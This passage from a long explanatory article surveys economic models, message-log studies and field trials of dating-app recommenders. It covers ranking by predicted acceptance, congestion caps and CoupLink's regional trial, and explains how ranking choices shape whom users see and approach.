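*Facilitating the Search for Partners on Matching Platforms* (Kanoria and Saban, 2021) considers who may make the first move. People again have personal tastes, but they must inspect a candidate to find out how much they like them. The paper calls the two sides workers and employers, but also applies the model to dating. Suppose twice as many workers as employers join, and each inspection subtracts 0.01 on a scale where the best match is worth 1. Workers then propose to everyone without looking and average 0.25, while employers choose among the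 proposals and average 0.86. If the platform stops workers from proposing, employers have to start, and workers can turn down poor offers. The workers' average rises to 0.32 and the employers' falls to 0.83. Bumble's old rule that women make the first move worked in this way, as the app had more men than women.

Kanoria and Saban then let some workers be more valuable than others to every employer. Suppose 100 employers, 40 of these better workers and 100 ordinary ones arrive in the same period, and a better worker is worth an extra 0.5. About 50 employers become "reachers", who consider only better workers. Around 40 of them find one and 10 leave unmatched. The rest are "settlers", who also consider ordinary workers. When looking closely at a worker takes almost no effort, a reacher has an 80 per cent chance of a match worth 1.25 on average, and a settler is nearly certain of one worth 1.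 Both can therefore expect about 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

Ordinary workers lose out because reachers wait so long that they make up most of the employers in the market at any moment. Most proposals from ordinary workers therefore go unread, and these workers average only 0.25. If the platform stops workers from proposing and hides which ones are better, every employer finds a match. Ordinary workers then average 0.43, and nobody else is worse off.

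In this model, discouraging people from holding out for reach options helps others without making the people discouraged worse off. But the platform hides a label rather than a person, so every employer still has the same chance of meeting one of the 40. An app that ranks by predicted acceptance gives some users a much smaller chance of meeting a popular person than it gives others. The employers in the model are also all alike, so the better workers are equally likely to choose any of them.

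### How markets sort into classes

In *Marriage and Class* (1997), Kenneth Burdett and Melvyn Coles instead assume that everyone agrees on who is more desirable. Single people meet at random, marry only if both agree, and prefer to marry sooner rather than later. The market then divides into classes whose members marry only each other.

To see why, suppose desirability is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a marriage is worth the partner's desirability, and newcomers replace the people who marry. Suppose too that waiting for the next meeting reduces the value of its outcome by a fifth. The most desirable woman, whom every man would accept, should then accept any man above 0.5. If she keeps looking with that minimum, her next meeting is worth 0.625 on average, which the wait reduces to 0.5. Every man above 0.5 is therefore acceptable to her and to all the other women he might want, so he has the same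 choices as the most desirable man and sets the same minimum. The same is true of women, so everyone above 0.5 belongs to one class. People below 0.5 can't marry into it, and the next class runs from about 0.19 to 0.5.

Suppose an app predicts acceptance perfectly and shows people in the top class only to each other, at the same pace as before. They no longer spend meetings on people they would refuse, so they raise their minimum from 0.5 to about 0.61. A woman at 0.55, who could once have married a man at 0.9, now falls outside the top class. If the app learns the new pattern and again shows the top class only to each other, the minimum rises further and eventually settles at two-thirds.

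In this example, people between 0.5 and two-thirds have lost the chance of a highly desirable partner, even though no one's tastes have changed and every prediction was correct when the app made it. Those who understand this will lower the minimum they accept. The effect depends on how much people agree about who is desirable. If tastes were entirely personal, as in the model of Halaburda and colleagues, there would be no common ranking to divide into classes.

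### When steering relieves crowding

Shared tastes also determine whether ranking by predicted acceptance spreads approaches out or concentrates them. Ranking by the user's own liking sends many people to the same popular users. Ranking by predicted acceptance sends some of them to other users instead, because popular users accept a smaller share of the people who like them. This reduces crowding if different users are likely to be accepted by different people.

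If the recommender steers everyone toward the same people, the crowd moves to them. In the dating example, 100 showings of X bring 3 matches and 100 showings of Y bring 12. If Y has time for only three dates, nine of those matches lead nowhere, and showing Y is no better than showing X. If each user is shown a different Y, all 12 matches can lead to dates. People who are friendly, active and not very selective are the most likely to be recommended to everyone at once.

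Simulations support this distinction. *Fast and Examination-agnostic Reciprocal Recommendation in Matching Markets* (Tomita, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) compared ranking by the product of the two sides' scores with a method that also accounts for competition. Ranking by the product did about as well when tastes were mostly personal, but worse when half or three-quarters of each score came from popularity that everyone recognised.

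However, a platform may not want to spread attention evenly. In *Popularity Bias in Online Dating Platforms* (2024), Musa Eren Celdir, Soo-Haeng Cho and Elina Hwang found that a large dating platform in Asia recommended users more often the more popular they were. In their model, equal exposure could reduce both the platform's revenue and the number of matches, while extra exposure for popular users can produce more matches as long as those users don't become too selective. A company that shows popular people widely may therefore be responding to what keeps users active, even if many of the likes those users send go unanswered.

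### Recommenders that compute an equilibrium

Some engineers design rankings that account for competition among users for the same people. *Matching Theory-based Recommender Systems in Online Dating* (Tomita, Togashi and Moriwaki, 2022) describes a plan to do this at tapple, a Japanese dating app with more than seven million registered users. The aim was to stop a few "super stars" from receiving more likes than they had time to look at.

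Their method borrows an economic model of marriage in which one partner can compensate the other. Nobody on the app pays anything, and the payments exist only inside the calculation. The computer raises the imaginary price of a match with a popular person until the demand from both sides balances. In the simplest version, the score for a pair is

exp((*a* + *b*)/2) × √*u* × √*v*

where *a* and *b* are the two people's estimated liking for each other, and *u* and *v* are the chances that each of them stays unmatched in the balanced market. Popular people rarely stay unmatched, which lowers their scores. If one candidate would stay unmatched 4 per cent of the time and another 9 per cent, the square roots are 0.2 and 0.3. The more popular candidate ranks first only if the liking term is more than one and a half times as large.

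Spreading attention in this way can be unfair to individuals. A platform could raise the total number of matches by giving some users poor lists so that they compete less with others. Tomita (2026), in *MODE*, proposes a test that holds everyone else's list fixed and measures how many more matches a user could expect from their best possible list. If that number is zero for every user, no one is being given a worse list for the sake of the total. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice.

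MODE looks for such lists by trial and correction:

1. It starts with any set of lists, even random ones.
2. For each receiver, it works out how many people the receiver prefers to a given user are likely to apply, and so how likely the receiver is to look at that user's application.
3. It multiplies the user's chance of applying by the chance that the receiver looks and says yes, and sorts the user's list by the result.
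4. It repeats this for everyone until the lists stop changing. If they start to go round in circles, it keeps the set with the most expected matches.

Suppose, with the same ten men, that the woman always looks at a like from her favourite, looks at one from her second choice half the time, at one from her third choice a third of the time, and so on. Her favourite has a 0.5 chance with her, but her second choice has only 0.25. He and the eight men below him do better with other women who would accept them with probability 0.3, so only her favourite still has her at the top of his list.

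In simulated markets, about 10 per cent of users could still have had a better list under MODE, but their combined loss was close to zero and much smaller than under any other method. MODE produced about as many expected matches as methods that maximise the total directly. With 100 employers and 150 candidates, those methods took more than ten hours and MODE took a few seconds. Tomita also simulated matches on a large dating platform, using tastes estimated from the likes and replies of about 1,000 users of each gender. In that simulation, MODE produced over 10 per cent more matches than any other method that could handle a market of that size.

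The test measures how good a list is by the number of matches the user can expect, so, like ranking by the product, it ignores how much each match is worth to the user. A user could pass the test with no reach options near the top of the list, even if they would gladly give up four matches with people like Y for one with X. Passing shows that the platform hasn't sacrificed a user's matches for other people's, but the user may still not be seeing the people they most want.

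### Predictions that change their own data

All these methods start from estimates of who would accept whom, and the recommendations affect the data those estimates are based on. "Performative Prediction," a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, calls such predictions performative, meaning that acting on them changes the outcome they were meant to predict.

Suppose Jo and Kim each say yes to a like with probability 0.6 when they get few likes, and that the probability falls by 0.05 for every man the app sends. The app has ten men to place and at first rates Jo slightly higher, so it sends all ten to her. Her acceptance rate falls to 0.1, and there is one match. The app retrains on this result, sends all ten men to Kim, and gets one match again. After the next retraining, it switches back to Jo. Each prediction fits the latest data but becomes wrong as soon as the app uses it. If the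 app sent five men to each woman, both would accept with probability 0.35, the app would average 3.5 matches, and a prediction of 0.35 would stay correct.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if it remains the best fit to the data that its own use produces. They proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the predictions affect the data only mildly. A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. In the marriage example, the app's predictions also settle down, but only after the top class has shrunk, and their accuracy would look excellent throughout.

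Other errors persist because the app never collects the data that would correct them. In the records that Tomita used, a like or a pass exists only if the app showed the profile, and a reply exists only if the user sent a like, so there is no record of how a candidate would have answered a user who never saw them. An app that overestimates a candidate's interest shows the candidate, collects refusals and lowers its estimate, but if it underestimates that interest, it hides the candidate and gets no replies that could raise the estimate. Over time, the remaining errors will therefore tend to be underestimates about people the user rarely sees.

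An app can guard against this by occasionally showing users people it expects to refuse them. Tomita, Togashi and Moriwaki list the balance between trying new options and using what the system already knows as a direction for future work. The app may lose few matches by experimenting. Suppose it estimates that X would accept users of a certain kind with probability 0.05, but the true figure might be 0.2. Twenty likes from such users would bring about one like back if the probability is 0.05 and four if it is 0.2, so the result would be a rough but useful guide to which is right. Since these users like X 60 per cent of the time, the app would need to show X about 33 times to get twenty likes. Showing X instead of Y those 33 times would lose about three matches if 0.05 is right, and none if 0.2 is right, because X would then produce as many matches as Y. Those matches would also be with someone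 the users are twice as likely to like.

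## Records of dating sites: whom people approach and who replies

An app that shows users people who will probably reject them gains information only if users approach those people anyway. Message logs from dating sites suggest that most users would. Unlike surveys of couples, these logs include unanswered messages, so researchers can compare the people users approached with those who replied.

Bruch and Newman (2018), in *Aspirational pursuit of mates in online dating markets*, analysed the messages of nearly 187,000 people on a popular free dating site in January 2014. The users lived in New York, Boston, Chicago and Seattle and were looking for a partner of the opposite sex. Most received no more than a handful of first messages. The most popular, a 30-year-old woman in New York, received 1,504, or about one every half hour throughout the month.

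### A ranking built from messages

To find out whether people aim above themselves, researchers first have to decide who stands above whom. A simple count would give a message from someone in great demand the same weight as one from someone who writes to everybody. Bruch and Newman instead used PageRank, a method that Google's founders devised to rank web pages. Each person's score is

1 + 0.85 × the sum of (sender's score ÷ number of people the sender has written to)

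The sum covers everyone who has written to that person. Replies count as messages because men sent over 80 per cent of first messages and women showed their tastes mainly by whom they answered.

Suppose Dan writes to Gia and Hana, Eli writes only to Gia, and Gia writes back to Dan. The computer can start everyone at 1 and apply the formula repeatedly until the scores stop changing:

| Person | Start | After one round | After two rounds | Final score |
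|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 1 | 1.85 | 2.93 | 4.03 |
| Eli | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gia | 1 | 2.28 | 2.64 | 3.56 |
| Hana | 1 | 1.43 | 1.79 | 2.71 |

Eli keeps the minimum score because nobody wrote to him. Dan scores well above Eli because of a single reply from Gia, who is in demand herself. Dan's message to Hana counts half as much as it would if he had written to nobody else.

Bruch and Newman ranked the men and the women of each city separately by score, from 0 for the least desirable to 1 for the most. The desirability gap of a message is the receiver's rank minus the sender's. The gap is +1 for Eli's message to Gia, 0 for Dan's message to Gia, and −1 for Dan's message to Hana.

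### What "25 per cent higher" means

For each user, Bruch and Newman took the median gap of the first messages that the user sent. These medians averaged 0.26 for men and 0.23 for women, hence the figure of about 25 per cent, which means a quarter of the length of the ranking. A man halfway up the men's ranking who aimed as high as the average man would write to women about three-quarters of the way up the women's. Those women were not necessarily 25 per cent better looking, nor did they necessarily get 25 per cent more messages. The figure is also an average, not a minimum, although The Outline's *If you message first in online dating* reported that people write to those "at least 25 percent more desirable".

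The most common gap was close to zero, but most users aimed higher than that and hardly any aimed much lower. The pattern was nearly the same in all four cities.

Bruch and Newman acknowledge that some of this pattern comes from how they measure rank. People who receive many messages tend to rank high, so messages tend to go to high-ranking people almost by definition. But the definition does not explain why the most common gap in rank is near zero or why so few people aim low, and these details are better evidence of how users choose.

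In an earlier study, Taylor and colleagues found that popular daters tended to write to other popular daters, and concluded that people approach those about as popular as themselves. Bruch and Newman object that the correlation would be just as strong if everyone wrote to people a fixed distance above themselves in popularity.

The ranking also reflects users' preferences for some groups over others. Women's average desirability fell steadily from age 18 to 60, while men's rose until about 50. Asian women and white men ranked highest. A postgraduate degree was associated with a higher rank for men and a lower one for women. An app that used such a score to decide whom to show would reproduce these preferences in its recommendations.

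### What aiming high brings

Most first messages got no answer, and men's did much worse than women's:

| City | First messages per man | Share answered | First messages per woman | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 23.3 | 15% | 9.4 | 34% |
| Boston | 14.6 | 17% | 6.3 | 37% |
| Chicago | 19.0 | 18% | 10.2 | 40% |
| Seattle | 12.4 | 20% | 7.8 | 45% |

The chance of a reply fell as the gap in rank widened. Men were more than twice as likely to hear back from women ranked below them as from women ranked above them, who never answered more than 21 per cent of the time. A man who could write to only one woman would therefore gain more on average by choosing one ranked above him only if a match with her improved on his prospects more than twice as much as a match with one ranked below him. But he can usually write to both, and Bruch and Newman consider messaging two or three times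 as many people a modest effort for a date with someone more desirable.

The users who aimed highest sent fewer messages than others and wrote longer ones, in some cases up to twice as long. Longer messages went with slightly more replies, but only for women and for men in Seattle. Women used more positive words when writing to more desirable men, while men used fewer when writing to more desirable women.

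Most people wrote to a mix of ambitious and safer choices, much as portfolio theory recommends. Those who aimed highest wrote to a narrower range, and Bruch and Newman contrast them with university applicants, who spread their risk. The scale may explain part of this narrowness, because someone can have an average gap of 0.7 only by ranking in the bottom 30 per cent and writing mostly to people near the top, which leaves little room for variety.

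### Whether people avoid likely refusals

A user can write to people more desirable than themselves and still avoid writing to the ones they like best. Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely (2010), in *Matching and Sorting in Online Dating*, looked for this behaviour among 3,004 men and 2,783 women in Boston and San Diego over three and a half months in 2003. Their data showed which profiles each user opened and whom the user then emailed. Men emailed 12.7 per cent of the women whose profiles they opened, and women emailed 8.2 per cent of the men.

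In one test, students rated the attractiveness of users' photos. Whatever their own looks, users were more likely to email people whose photos were rated more attractive. If unattractive users had feared rejection, they should have become less likely to write once a photo was too attractive.

The other test used the job-search model's rule for when an approach is worth making. Hitsch and colleagues estimated each person's chance of a reply and checked whether a low chance made people less likely to approach someone. It barely deterred men. By the study's estimates, a fall in that chance from 50 to 5 per cent deterred them about a fortieth as much as a one-standard-deviation drop in the woman's looks rating.

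For women, the same calculation gives an effect about as large as that of one standard deviation in looks, but the margin of error is more than twice the estimate. Hitsch and colleagues concluded that fear of refusal mattered little for either sex. Their figures support this well for men, but the estimate for women is too imprecise to confirm it or rule it out.

In a study described by Medical Xpress (2016), men wrote to attractive women regardless of their own looks, while women seemed to consider whether they would get an answer. Zhai, one of the researchers, pointed out that women got far more replies. Those replies are weak evidence that women were cautious, because on a site where men receive few messages, women would get more replies even if they were not.

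Yoo, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Search Frictions, Sorting, and Matching in Two-Sided Markets*, found that users of another platform seemed to guess whether someone would accept them from how similar that person was to them. When the platform told randomly chosen users which people had already liked them, those users started more conversations with people unlike themselves. Because the users were chosen at random, this result is better evidence than a pattern in ordinary records. It suggests that some users had been passing over people they liked because they expected a refusal.

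### How close real matches come to stable ones

A market in which people hold back, or never find each other, should produce different couples from deferred acceptance. Hitsch and colleagues estimated users' tastes from their first emails and ran the procedure on a computer. They compared the results with real pairs who had exchanged contact details or used phrases such as "let's meet". The table gives the correlation between partners on each trait, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one:

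| Trait | Real pairs | Deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Looks | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Height | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Income | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Years of education | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The computed matches would have given men partners who ranked higher on their preference lists by 4.6 per cent of the list's length, and women partners who ranked higher by 3.8 per cent. Even these small gains may not be real, because Hitsch and colleagues found apparent gains of 8.3 and 7.6 per cent when they applied the same method to simulated couples who were already in a stable matching.

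Real partners also ranked close to users' first choices, on average 7.1 per cent of the way down the list for men and 5.7 per cent for women. If everyone had agreed on who was most desirable, the average would have been about 50 per cent. Differences in taste seem to have reduced competition, so most people could get someone they liked a lot.

This conclusion covers only users who got at least one match, and it may overstate how personal tastes are. The model treats any attraction that recorded traits can't explain as specific to the two people involved. If everyone likes a woman's sense of humour, the model counts this as many separate personal tastes and so underestimates how many men are competing for her.

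Yoo and colleagues estimated much larger losses on their platform. In their model, removing every obstacle to finding a willing partner would move the average partner up men's preference lists by 9.9 percentage points and up women's by 3.5. The tendency of popular people to pair off with each other would also fall by about 40 per cent. The trial removed only one of the obstacles, so it did not test these estimates directly.

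### An app that sorted people by distance

A site can encourage people to aim high by showing them its most popular members. Topinkova and Diviak (2025), in *It takes two to tango*, studied a Czech app where this was less of a concern because, according to its operators, it showed the nearest users first. A swipe notified the other person at once, and that person had 24 hours to accept. In July 2017 the sample included 2,321 users in Prague and 624 in Brno, and fewer than a quarter of them were women.

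Topinkova and Diviak concluded that men, but not women, pursued people more desirable than themselves. They measured desirability by the share of the opposite sex who swiped on a person. In Brno, men swiped on women whose share was on average 16 percentage points higher than their own, and in Prague the gap was 7.5 points. Women swiped on men whose share was lower than their own, by 3 points in Brno and 2 points in Prague.

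The disagreement with Bruch and Newman comes largely from measuring men and women on the same popularity scale. Women received so many more swipes than men that a woman could choose one of the most popular men in Brno and still count as aiming down. The averages and spreads that Topinkova and Diviak report allow the people chosen to be compared with the average for their own sex instead. The average woman in Brno received 35 swipes, and the average swipe by a man went to a woman who received about 90. The average man received 1.6 swipes, and the average swipe by a woman went to a man who received about 5. Both sexes therefore favoured people who were popular for their sex.

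Women's swipes are also a poor guide to whom they would have approached. About nine in ten of these swipes were part of a mutual match, probably because women mostly answered men who had swiped on them first.

Mutual matches were much more even in standing than men's swipes, with a gap of about 3 points in Brno and 2 in Prague. The men had not been looking for women of similar standing, so the evenness must have come from women's decisions about whom to accept. But in Prague, the gap was hardly smaller than random swiping would have produced.

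### Whether it pays to write first

In theory, deferred acceptance favours the side that proposes. Hitsch and colleagues ran the procedure once with men proposing and once with women proposing, and the correlations between partners were virtually identical in both runs. Writing first might still help on a real site, where someone who waits can choose only among the people who write.

Kreager and colleagues (2014, *Where have all the good men gone?*) examined six months of records from a dating site in a midsized city in the south-western United States, covering 8,259 men and 6,274 women. Both sexes tended to write to the most desirable people, however desirable they were themselves. As in the Czech data, sender and recipient were closer in desirability when the message got a reply. Women sent a quarter as many messages as men, and Kreager's team argued that women were missing out on the advantage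 of writing first.

Accounts differ on the size of that advantage. Topinkova and Diviak cite the study as evidence that women who write first get more desirable partners, but also cite one by Dinh and colleagues that found a penalty instead. In a summary from the University of Texas (2015), Kreager's co-author Shannon Cavanagh made the more modest claim that women who wrote first ended up with partners as desirable as those of women who waited, but didn't have to sort through less desirable suitors to find them.

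Cavanagh also reported that a woman who writes first is twice as likely to get a favourable answer as a man who does. The gap in reply rates is slightly larger in Bruch and Newman's four cities, and Worland (2016) reported a similar figure from the dating site OkCupid. But these figures compare women with men, so they don't show what a particular woman would gain by writing instead of waiting. Women who write first may also differ from women who wait, for example in how confident they are or how keen they are to meet someone.

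### Likes that nobody sees

Some unanswered approaches are not refusals. Lehmann, Terrier and Lalive (2023), in *Costs and Benefits of Congestion in Two-Sided Markets*, studied 8,788 men and 4,238 women who joined an app much like Tinder in 2014 and 2015. Men liked 53 per cent of the profiles they saw and women liked 11 per cent. A moderator had to approve each new profile, and other users could like it before its owner first logged in. By that first login, the average woman had 61.5 likes waiting and the average man had 3.

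Attractive women get more likes and may also be choosier, so a simple comparison of popular and unpopular women would mislead. Lehmann and colleagues used the fact that the number of men on the app changed from day to day. A woman who happened to join just before a busy day collected more likes, about 10 more for every 100 extra men. They used these differences to estimate what 100 more likes from other men do to the chances of a man who has liked the same woman:

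| Outcome for the man | Average | Effect of 100 more likes |
|---|---|---|
| She ever sees his profile | 51% | 23 percentage points lower |
| She likes him back | 4.6% | 2.2 percentage points lower |
| Time until they match, if they do | 1.8 days | 1.9 days longer |

A hundred more likes is a large increase, more than the average woman had waiting, but the effects on individual men add up. The average like went to a woman whom 113 other men had liked, and about four more likes were enough to keep one of those men from ever appearing on her screen.

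Women on average gained nothing from the extra likes, and only those who went through profiles faster than most benefited. For them, 100 more likes raised the share of men in their first session who had already liked them by 38 percentage points. This gave them more men to choose from, but Lehmann and colleagues did not measure whether these women ended up with better partners. The researchers warn that a policy to reduce crowding could hurt these women if it discouraged men they would have liked.

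These women became hardly any choosier when their prospects improved, although search theory predicts that they would. The men's chances fell mainly because women never saw them. The estimate may be off because the app also favoured recently active users, so on a busy day, newly active men could push a man who had been active earlier down a woman's feed even if they had not liked her.

Likes that women never see can also distort estimates of acceptance. Women in this sample returned 4.6 per cent of all likes, but about 9 per cent of those from men whose profiles they saw. A model that treats every unanswered like as a refusal would estimate a man's chance of acceptance at about half of what it is once a woman sees his profile. The error would be largest for the women who receive the most likes, who are a reach for most men.

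### Choices from an order the site had set

In all these records, software had already ordered the people users chose from. Topinkova and Diviak call the resulting distortion algorithmic confounding, meaning that patterns in the data come from the site's design as well as from its users. Suppose a site showed everyone only the upper half of the ranking, and users wrote to people from it at random. The average sender would be at 0.5 and the average recipient at 0.75, a gap of 0.25. That is almost exactly what Bruch and Newman found, yet in this example nobody tried to aim high.

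Their data rule out this extreme case. If it were true, the most desirable users would often have written to people well below them, and hardly anyone did. But a site that showed people others of similar or slightly higher standing could also produce that pattern. The app that Lehmann and colleagues studied gave priority to people whom many others had liked and to people who had already liked the user. Hitsch and colleagues avoided part of the problem by counting only profiles that users had opened, but users found those profiles in the site's search results. Even the Czech app showed some profiles before others, and it kept no record of which profiles each user had seen.

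A message is also no better than a like as a guide to whom someone wants. In the 1960s the psychologist Elaine Walster proposed that most people want the same highly desirable partners but approach someone of similar standing because they fear rejection or want better odds. A man who writes to a woman of similar standing may be doing this, he may like her best, or the app may never have shown him anyone else. A company can isolate the app's effect by changing the ranking for randomly chosen users and comparing them with the rest.

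## Trials that change whom a dating app shows

A company can test the effect of its ranking by changing it for some users and keeping it the same for others. Researchers have run such trials with dating companies in Japan, Taiwan, Israel and the United States. Most of the results are counts of likes, messages and matches. Fewer are about how sought-after the people shown or approached were, which is more relevant to the claim that apps narrow whom users pursue.

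### What the chance of a like back adds

The most detailed account comes from CoupLink, a Japanese dating service that more than 1.5 million people have joined. In *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations*, Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026) describe its ranking more exactly than Tinder or Hinge describe theirs. Each day the app gives users a list of people to like or skip, and users can also search for people on their own. Men send most of the first likes, so the study treats men as proposers and women as receivers. The study calls a mutual like a "date", which other apps would call a match, though the two people may never meet.

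For each possible pair, CoupLink multiplies four predictions:

- the chance that the man opens his recommendations the next day;
- the chance that he likes the woman when he sees her;
- the chance that she logs in within the next seven days;
- the chance that she likes him back once she sees his like.

If these four probabilities are 0.8, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the score is their product, 0.0112, or about one match for every 90 such recommendations. The predicted acceptance is the product of the last two, here 0.14. The man's chance of logging in is the same for every woman on his list, so it doesn't change their order.

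Acceptance is harder to predict than liking. Given one like that a woman returned and one that she didn't, CoupLink's model scores the returned like higher about 80 per cent of the time. The corresponding figure for men's first likes is 91 per cent.

Sekiya and colleagues used these predictions to simulate a market of about 8,000 men and 5,000 women in Kanto, the region around Tokyo. Each man got a list of 65 women. The table gives the results for one day, and the next part explains effective dates:

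| Ranking | Matches per man | Effective dates per man | Men with a match | Women with a match | Likes per woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| His liking only | 0.040 | 0.024 | 2.9% | 3.4% | 5.4 |
| Product | 0.123 | 0.058 | 5.1% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| CoupLink's existing ranking | 0.118 | 0.058 | 4.9% | 8.6% | 3.6 |
| Product with a cap on expected matches | 0.093 | 0.062 | 4.0% | 9.3% | 3.7 |

Adding the chance of a like back tripled the number of matches and cut likes by almost a third. The men saw as many women as before, so they liked a smaller share of them, but each like was about four and a half times as likely to lead to a match. This is the choice between X and Y across a whole market, with more matches among people whom users like less often. The men would be worse off only if a match from the first list was worth, on average, more than three times as much as one from the second.

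Matches per man tripled, but the share of men with at least one match rose by only about three-quarters, because some men got several.

Part of the gain may also come from predicting which women will log in, rather than which will like back. The product includes both chances, and the simulation introduces them together. Dropping women who have stopped using the app would raise matches without taking away any option a man really had. The same predictions also both order the lists and supply the simulated outcomes, so a simulation like this can't detect errors in the predictions.

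### Discounting matches with busy people

A threefold rise in matches overstates the gain if many of them are with the same few women. To correct for this, Sekiya and colleagues assume that each woman picks one of her matches that day at random and pursues only that one, which they call an effective date. If *X* other men have also matched with her that day, each man's chance of being picked is 1/(1 + *X*).

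Her other matches are many independent and individually unlikely events, so their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution. If she can expect *μ* matches a day, the average of 1/(1 + *X*) is then

(1 − *e*<sup>−*μ*</sup>)/*μ*

Multiplying a match by this factor gives its discounted value:

| Her expected matches per day | Value of each match | Her effective dates per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
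| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| 1.5 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

Three expected matches with one woman therefore count as 0.95 of an effective date. If the app spread them evenly over six women, they would count as 2.36. In the simulation, the discount removes more than half of the matches produced by the product ranking and reduces that ranking's lead over ranking by liking from threefold to 2.4-fold.

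Sekiya and colleagues chose random selection for simplicity, not to describe how women behave. It gives a woman's match with the man she likes best the same value as any other match. The count also restarts each day, so a woman with one new match every day for a week contributes seven effective dates, though she could hardly begin seven relationships. In data on real matches, the measure is the number of women who had at least one match that day, divided by the number of men. It shows how widely an app spreads matches, but not whether any of them led to a meeting.

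### A cap on each woman's expected matches

CoupLink's researchers then limited how much attention the app could send to any one woman. Sekiya and colleagues capped her expected matches rather than the number of men who see her profile, because she notices how many likes and matches she gets but never learns how many men saw her. Showing her to a man who would probably skip her therefore counts little toward the cap.

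They based the method on deferred acceptance, with each woman holding on to the best proposers until she reaches her cap. On a large app, working through all the proposals and refusals could take too long. But CoupLink scores each pair with a single number that serves as both people's preference, and Sekiya and colleagues prove that one pass through the pairs then gives the same result:

1. Sort all possible pairs from the highest score to the lowest.
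2. For each pair in turn, recommend the woman to the man if he has a free place on his list and she has room under her cap.
3. If she has room for only part of the pair's expected match, recommend her with a correspondingly lower probability.
4. If either has no room left, skip the pair.

This works because any man who comes up later has a lower score with her than the men she already holds, so she would never drop one of them for him.

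Suppose each man has one place on his list, each woman's cap is 0.5 expected matches, and the scores are:

| | Gia | Hana |
|---|---|---|
| Dan | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Eli | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Finn | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Without a cap, all three men see Gia. With the cap, Dan sees Gia and uses 0.3 of her allowance, leaving 0.2. Eli's score with her is 0.25, so the app shows him Gia with probability 0.8 (0.2/0.25) and Hana otherwise. Finn sees Hana. Expected matches fall from 0.75 to 0.65, while effective dates rise slightly, from 0.528 to 0.533.

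Finn, who had the lowest score with Gia, no longer sees her. A cap like this eases the crowding around a woman by hiding her from the men least likely to match with her. For some of those men, she would have been a reach.

The cap's effect depends heavily on how tight it is. In a smaller simulation with 1,000 men and 1,000 women, each man saw 25 women. Showing each woman to at most 25 men cut matches per man from 0.354 to 0.303 without raising effective dates. A looser limit of 40 men raised effective dates from 0.232 to 0.244. In the larger market, the best cap tested was 1.5 expected matches a day, about ten times what the average woman got, so it affected only a few women. Compared with CoupLink's existing ranking, this cap cut matches by about a fifth and raised effective dates by 7 per cent. More women but fewer men got at least one match.

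### Two weeks in Kanto

From 13 to 26 January 2026, CoupLink used the capped ranking in Kanto and kept the existing ranking in Kansai and Tokai, the regions around Osaka and Nagoya. Sekiya and colleagues chose whole regions because users in one local market compete for the same people. If only half the men in Tokyo had received new lists, the change would also have affected how much competition the other half faced.

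The researchers compared the change in Kanto with the change in the other two regions over the same days. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that happened in all three regions at once, such as a public holiday.

CoupLink already ranked people by the four-part product, with some adjustments to reduce crowding, so the trial tested the cap. Only the simulation compared ranking by liking with ranking by the product.

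The table shows the estimated effects per 1,000 men or women for each day of recommendations. An asterisk marks estimates that differ from zero at the usual 5 per cent level, by the study's own standard errors:

| Outcome | Predicted | Realised within two weeks | Realised, without the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches per 1,000 men | −3* | −2 | +3 |
| Effective dates per 1,000 men | +1* | +2 | +3* |
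| Men with a match | −1* | −1 | +2 |
| Women with a match | +4* | +3 | +5 |
| Likes received per 1,000 women | +415* | +264* | +334* |
| Messages sent per 1,000 men | – | −2 | 0 |
| Messages sent per 1,000 women | – | −4 | 0 |

The predicted outcomes changed as they had in the simulation, as expected, since they come from the same models that CoupLink used to make the lists. They show that the new ranking produced the kind of lists its designers intended, but they don't measure how users reacted to those lists.

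Of the real outcomes, only likes changed clearly, rising by about one per woman every four days. The number of matches didn't change detectably. Messaging fell slightly, and two of the four messaging estimates (messages sent by women and the share of men who sent any) were significant at the looser 10 per cent level. The claim in the paper's summary that the cap worked "without harming downstream engagement" fits the results that exclude the top 0.1 per cent better than the full results.

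Sekiya and colleagues left out that top 0.1 per cent, counted in woman-days, to see whether a few extreme cases had hidden a benefit for everyone else. Before the trial, the top 0.1 per cent of women in Kanto received 4.6 per cent of all recommendations. They liked men back exceptionally often, but their matches led to an exchange of messages only about a third as often as other women's matches did. Without these women, the estimates for matches and effective dates are all positive and the fall in messaging disappears. Leaving out the top 0.5 or 1 per cent gives similar results.

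However, the cap moves recommendations from these women to others, so leaving them out counts the gains but not the losses. The results would then look better even if the app had only redistributed the same matches. The results without these women do support the narrower claim that the other 99.9 per cent of women got more likes and probably more matches. The full results are a better guide to the market as a whole, and they show no gain in matches.

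Even the full results rest on a comparison of two areas. A local advertising campaign or a snowy weekend in Tokyo could produce a difference of this size. The analysis uses 56 daily figures, 28 for each area, but these aren't 56 independent tests of the ranking. Sekiya and colleagues call their significance levels suggestive for this reason. A stronger test would switch the ranking on and off at different times in many regions.

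### Who drew the crowd

The women at the top of CoupLink's lists liked men back unusually readily. Sekiya and colleagues attribute the worst crowding to this responsiveness rather than to general attractiveness or activity. On the app that Lehmann's team studied, by contrast, likes were concentrated on the most sought-after women, and the platform in *Popularity Bias in Online Dating Platforms* recommended popular users most. Ranking by the product apparently shifted the crowding on CoupLink from the people users most wanted to those most likely to say yes.

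The weakness is in the outcome CoupLink chose to predict, which was whether a woman would like a man back. The predictions were right about that, but a like was weak evidence that she wanted to talk. A ranking trained on exchanges of messages, which Meta says it partly uses, would place women lower if they liked men back but didn't go on to talk to them.

Men gave more likes during the trial. If they looked at as many profiles as before, they liked a larger share of them, which suggests that the cap also gave them lists closer to their own taste. Some of the loss of appeal under a product ranking may come from showing everyone the same very responsive people, and a cap could recover that appeal without giving up predicted acceptance. But the trial measured likes, matches and messages, not how sought-after the women were, so the additional likes may not have gone to women who were a reach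 for the men.

### More matches from fewer likes

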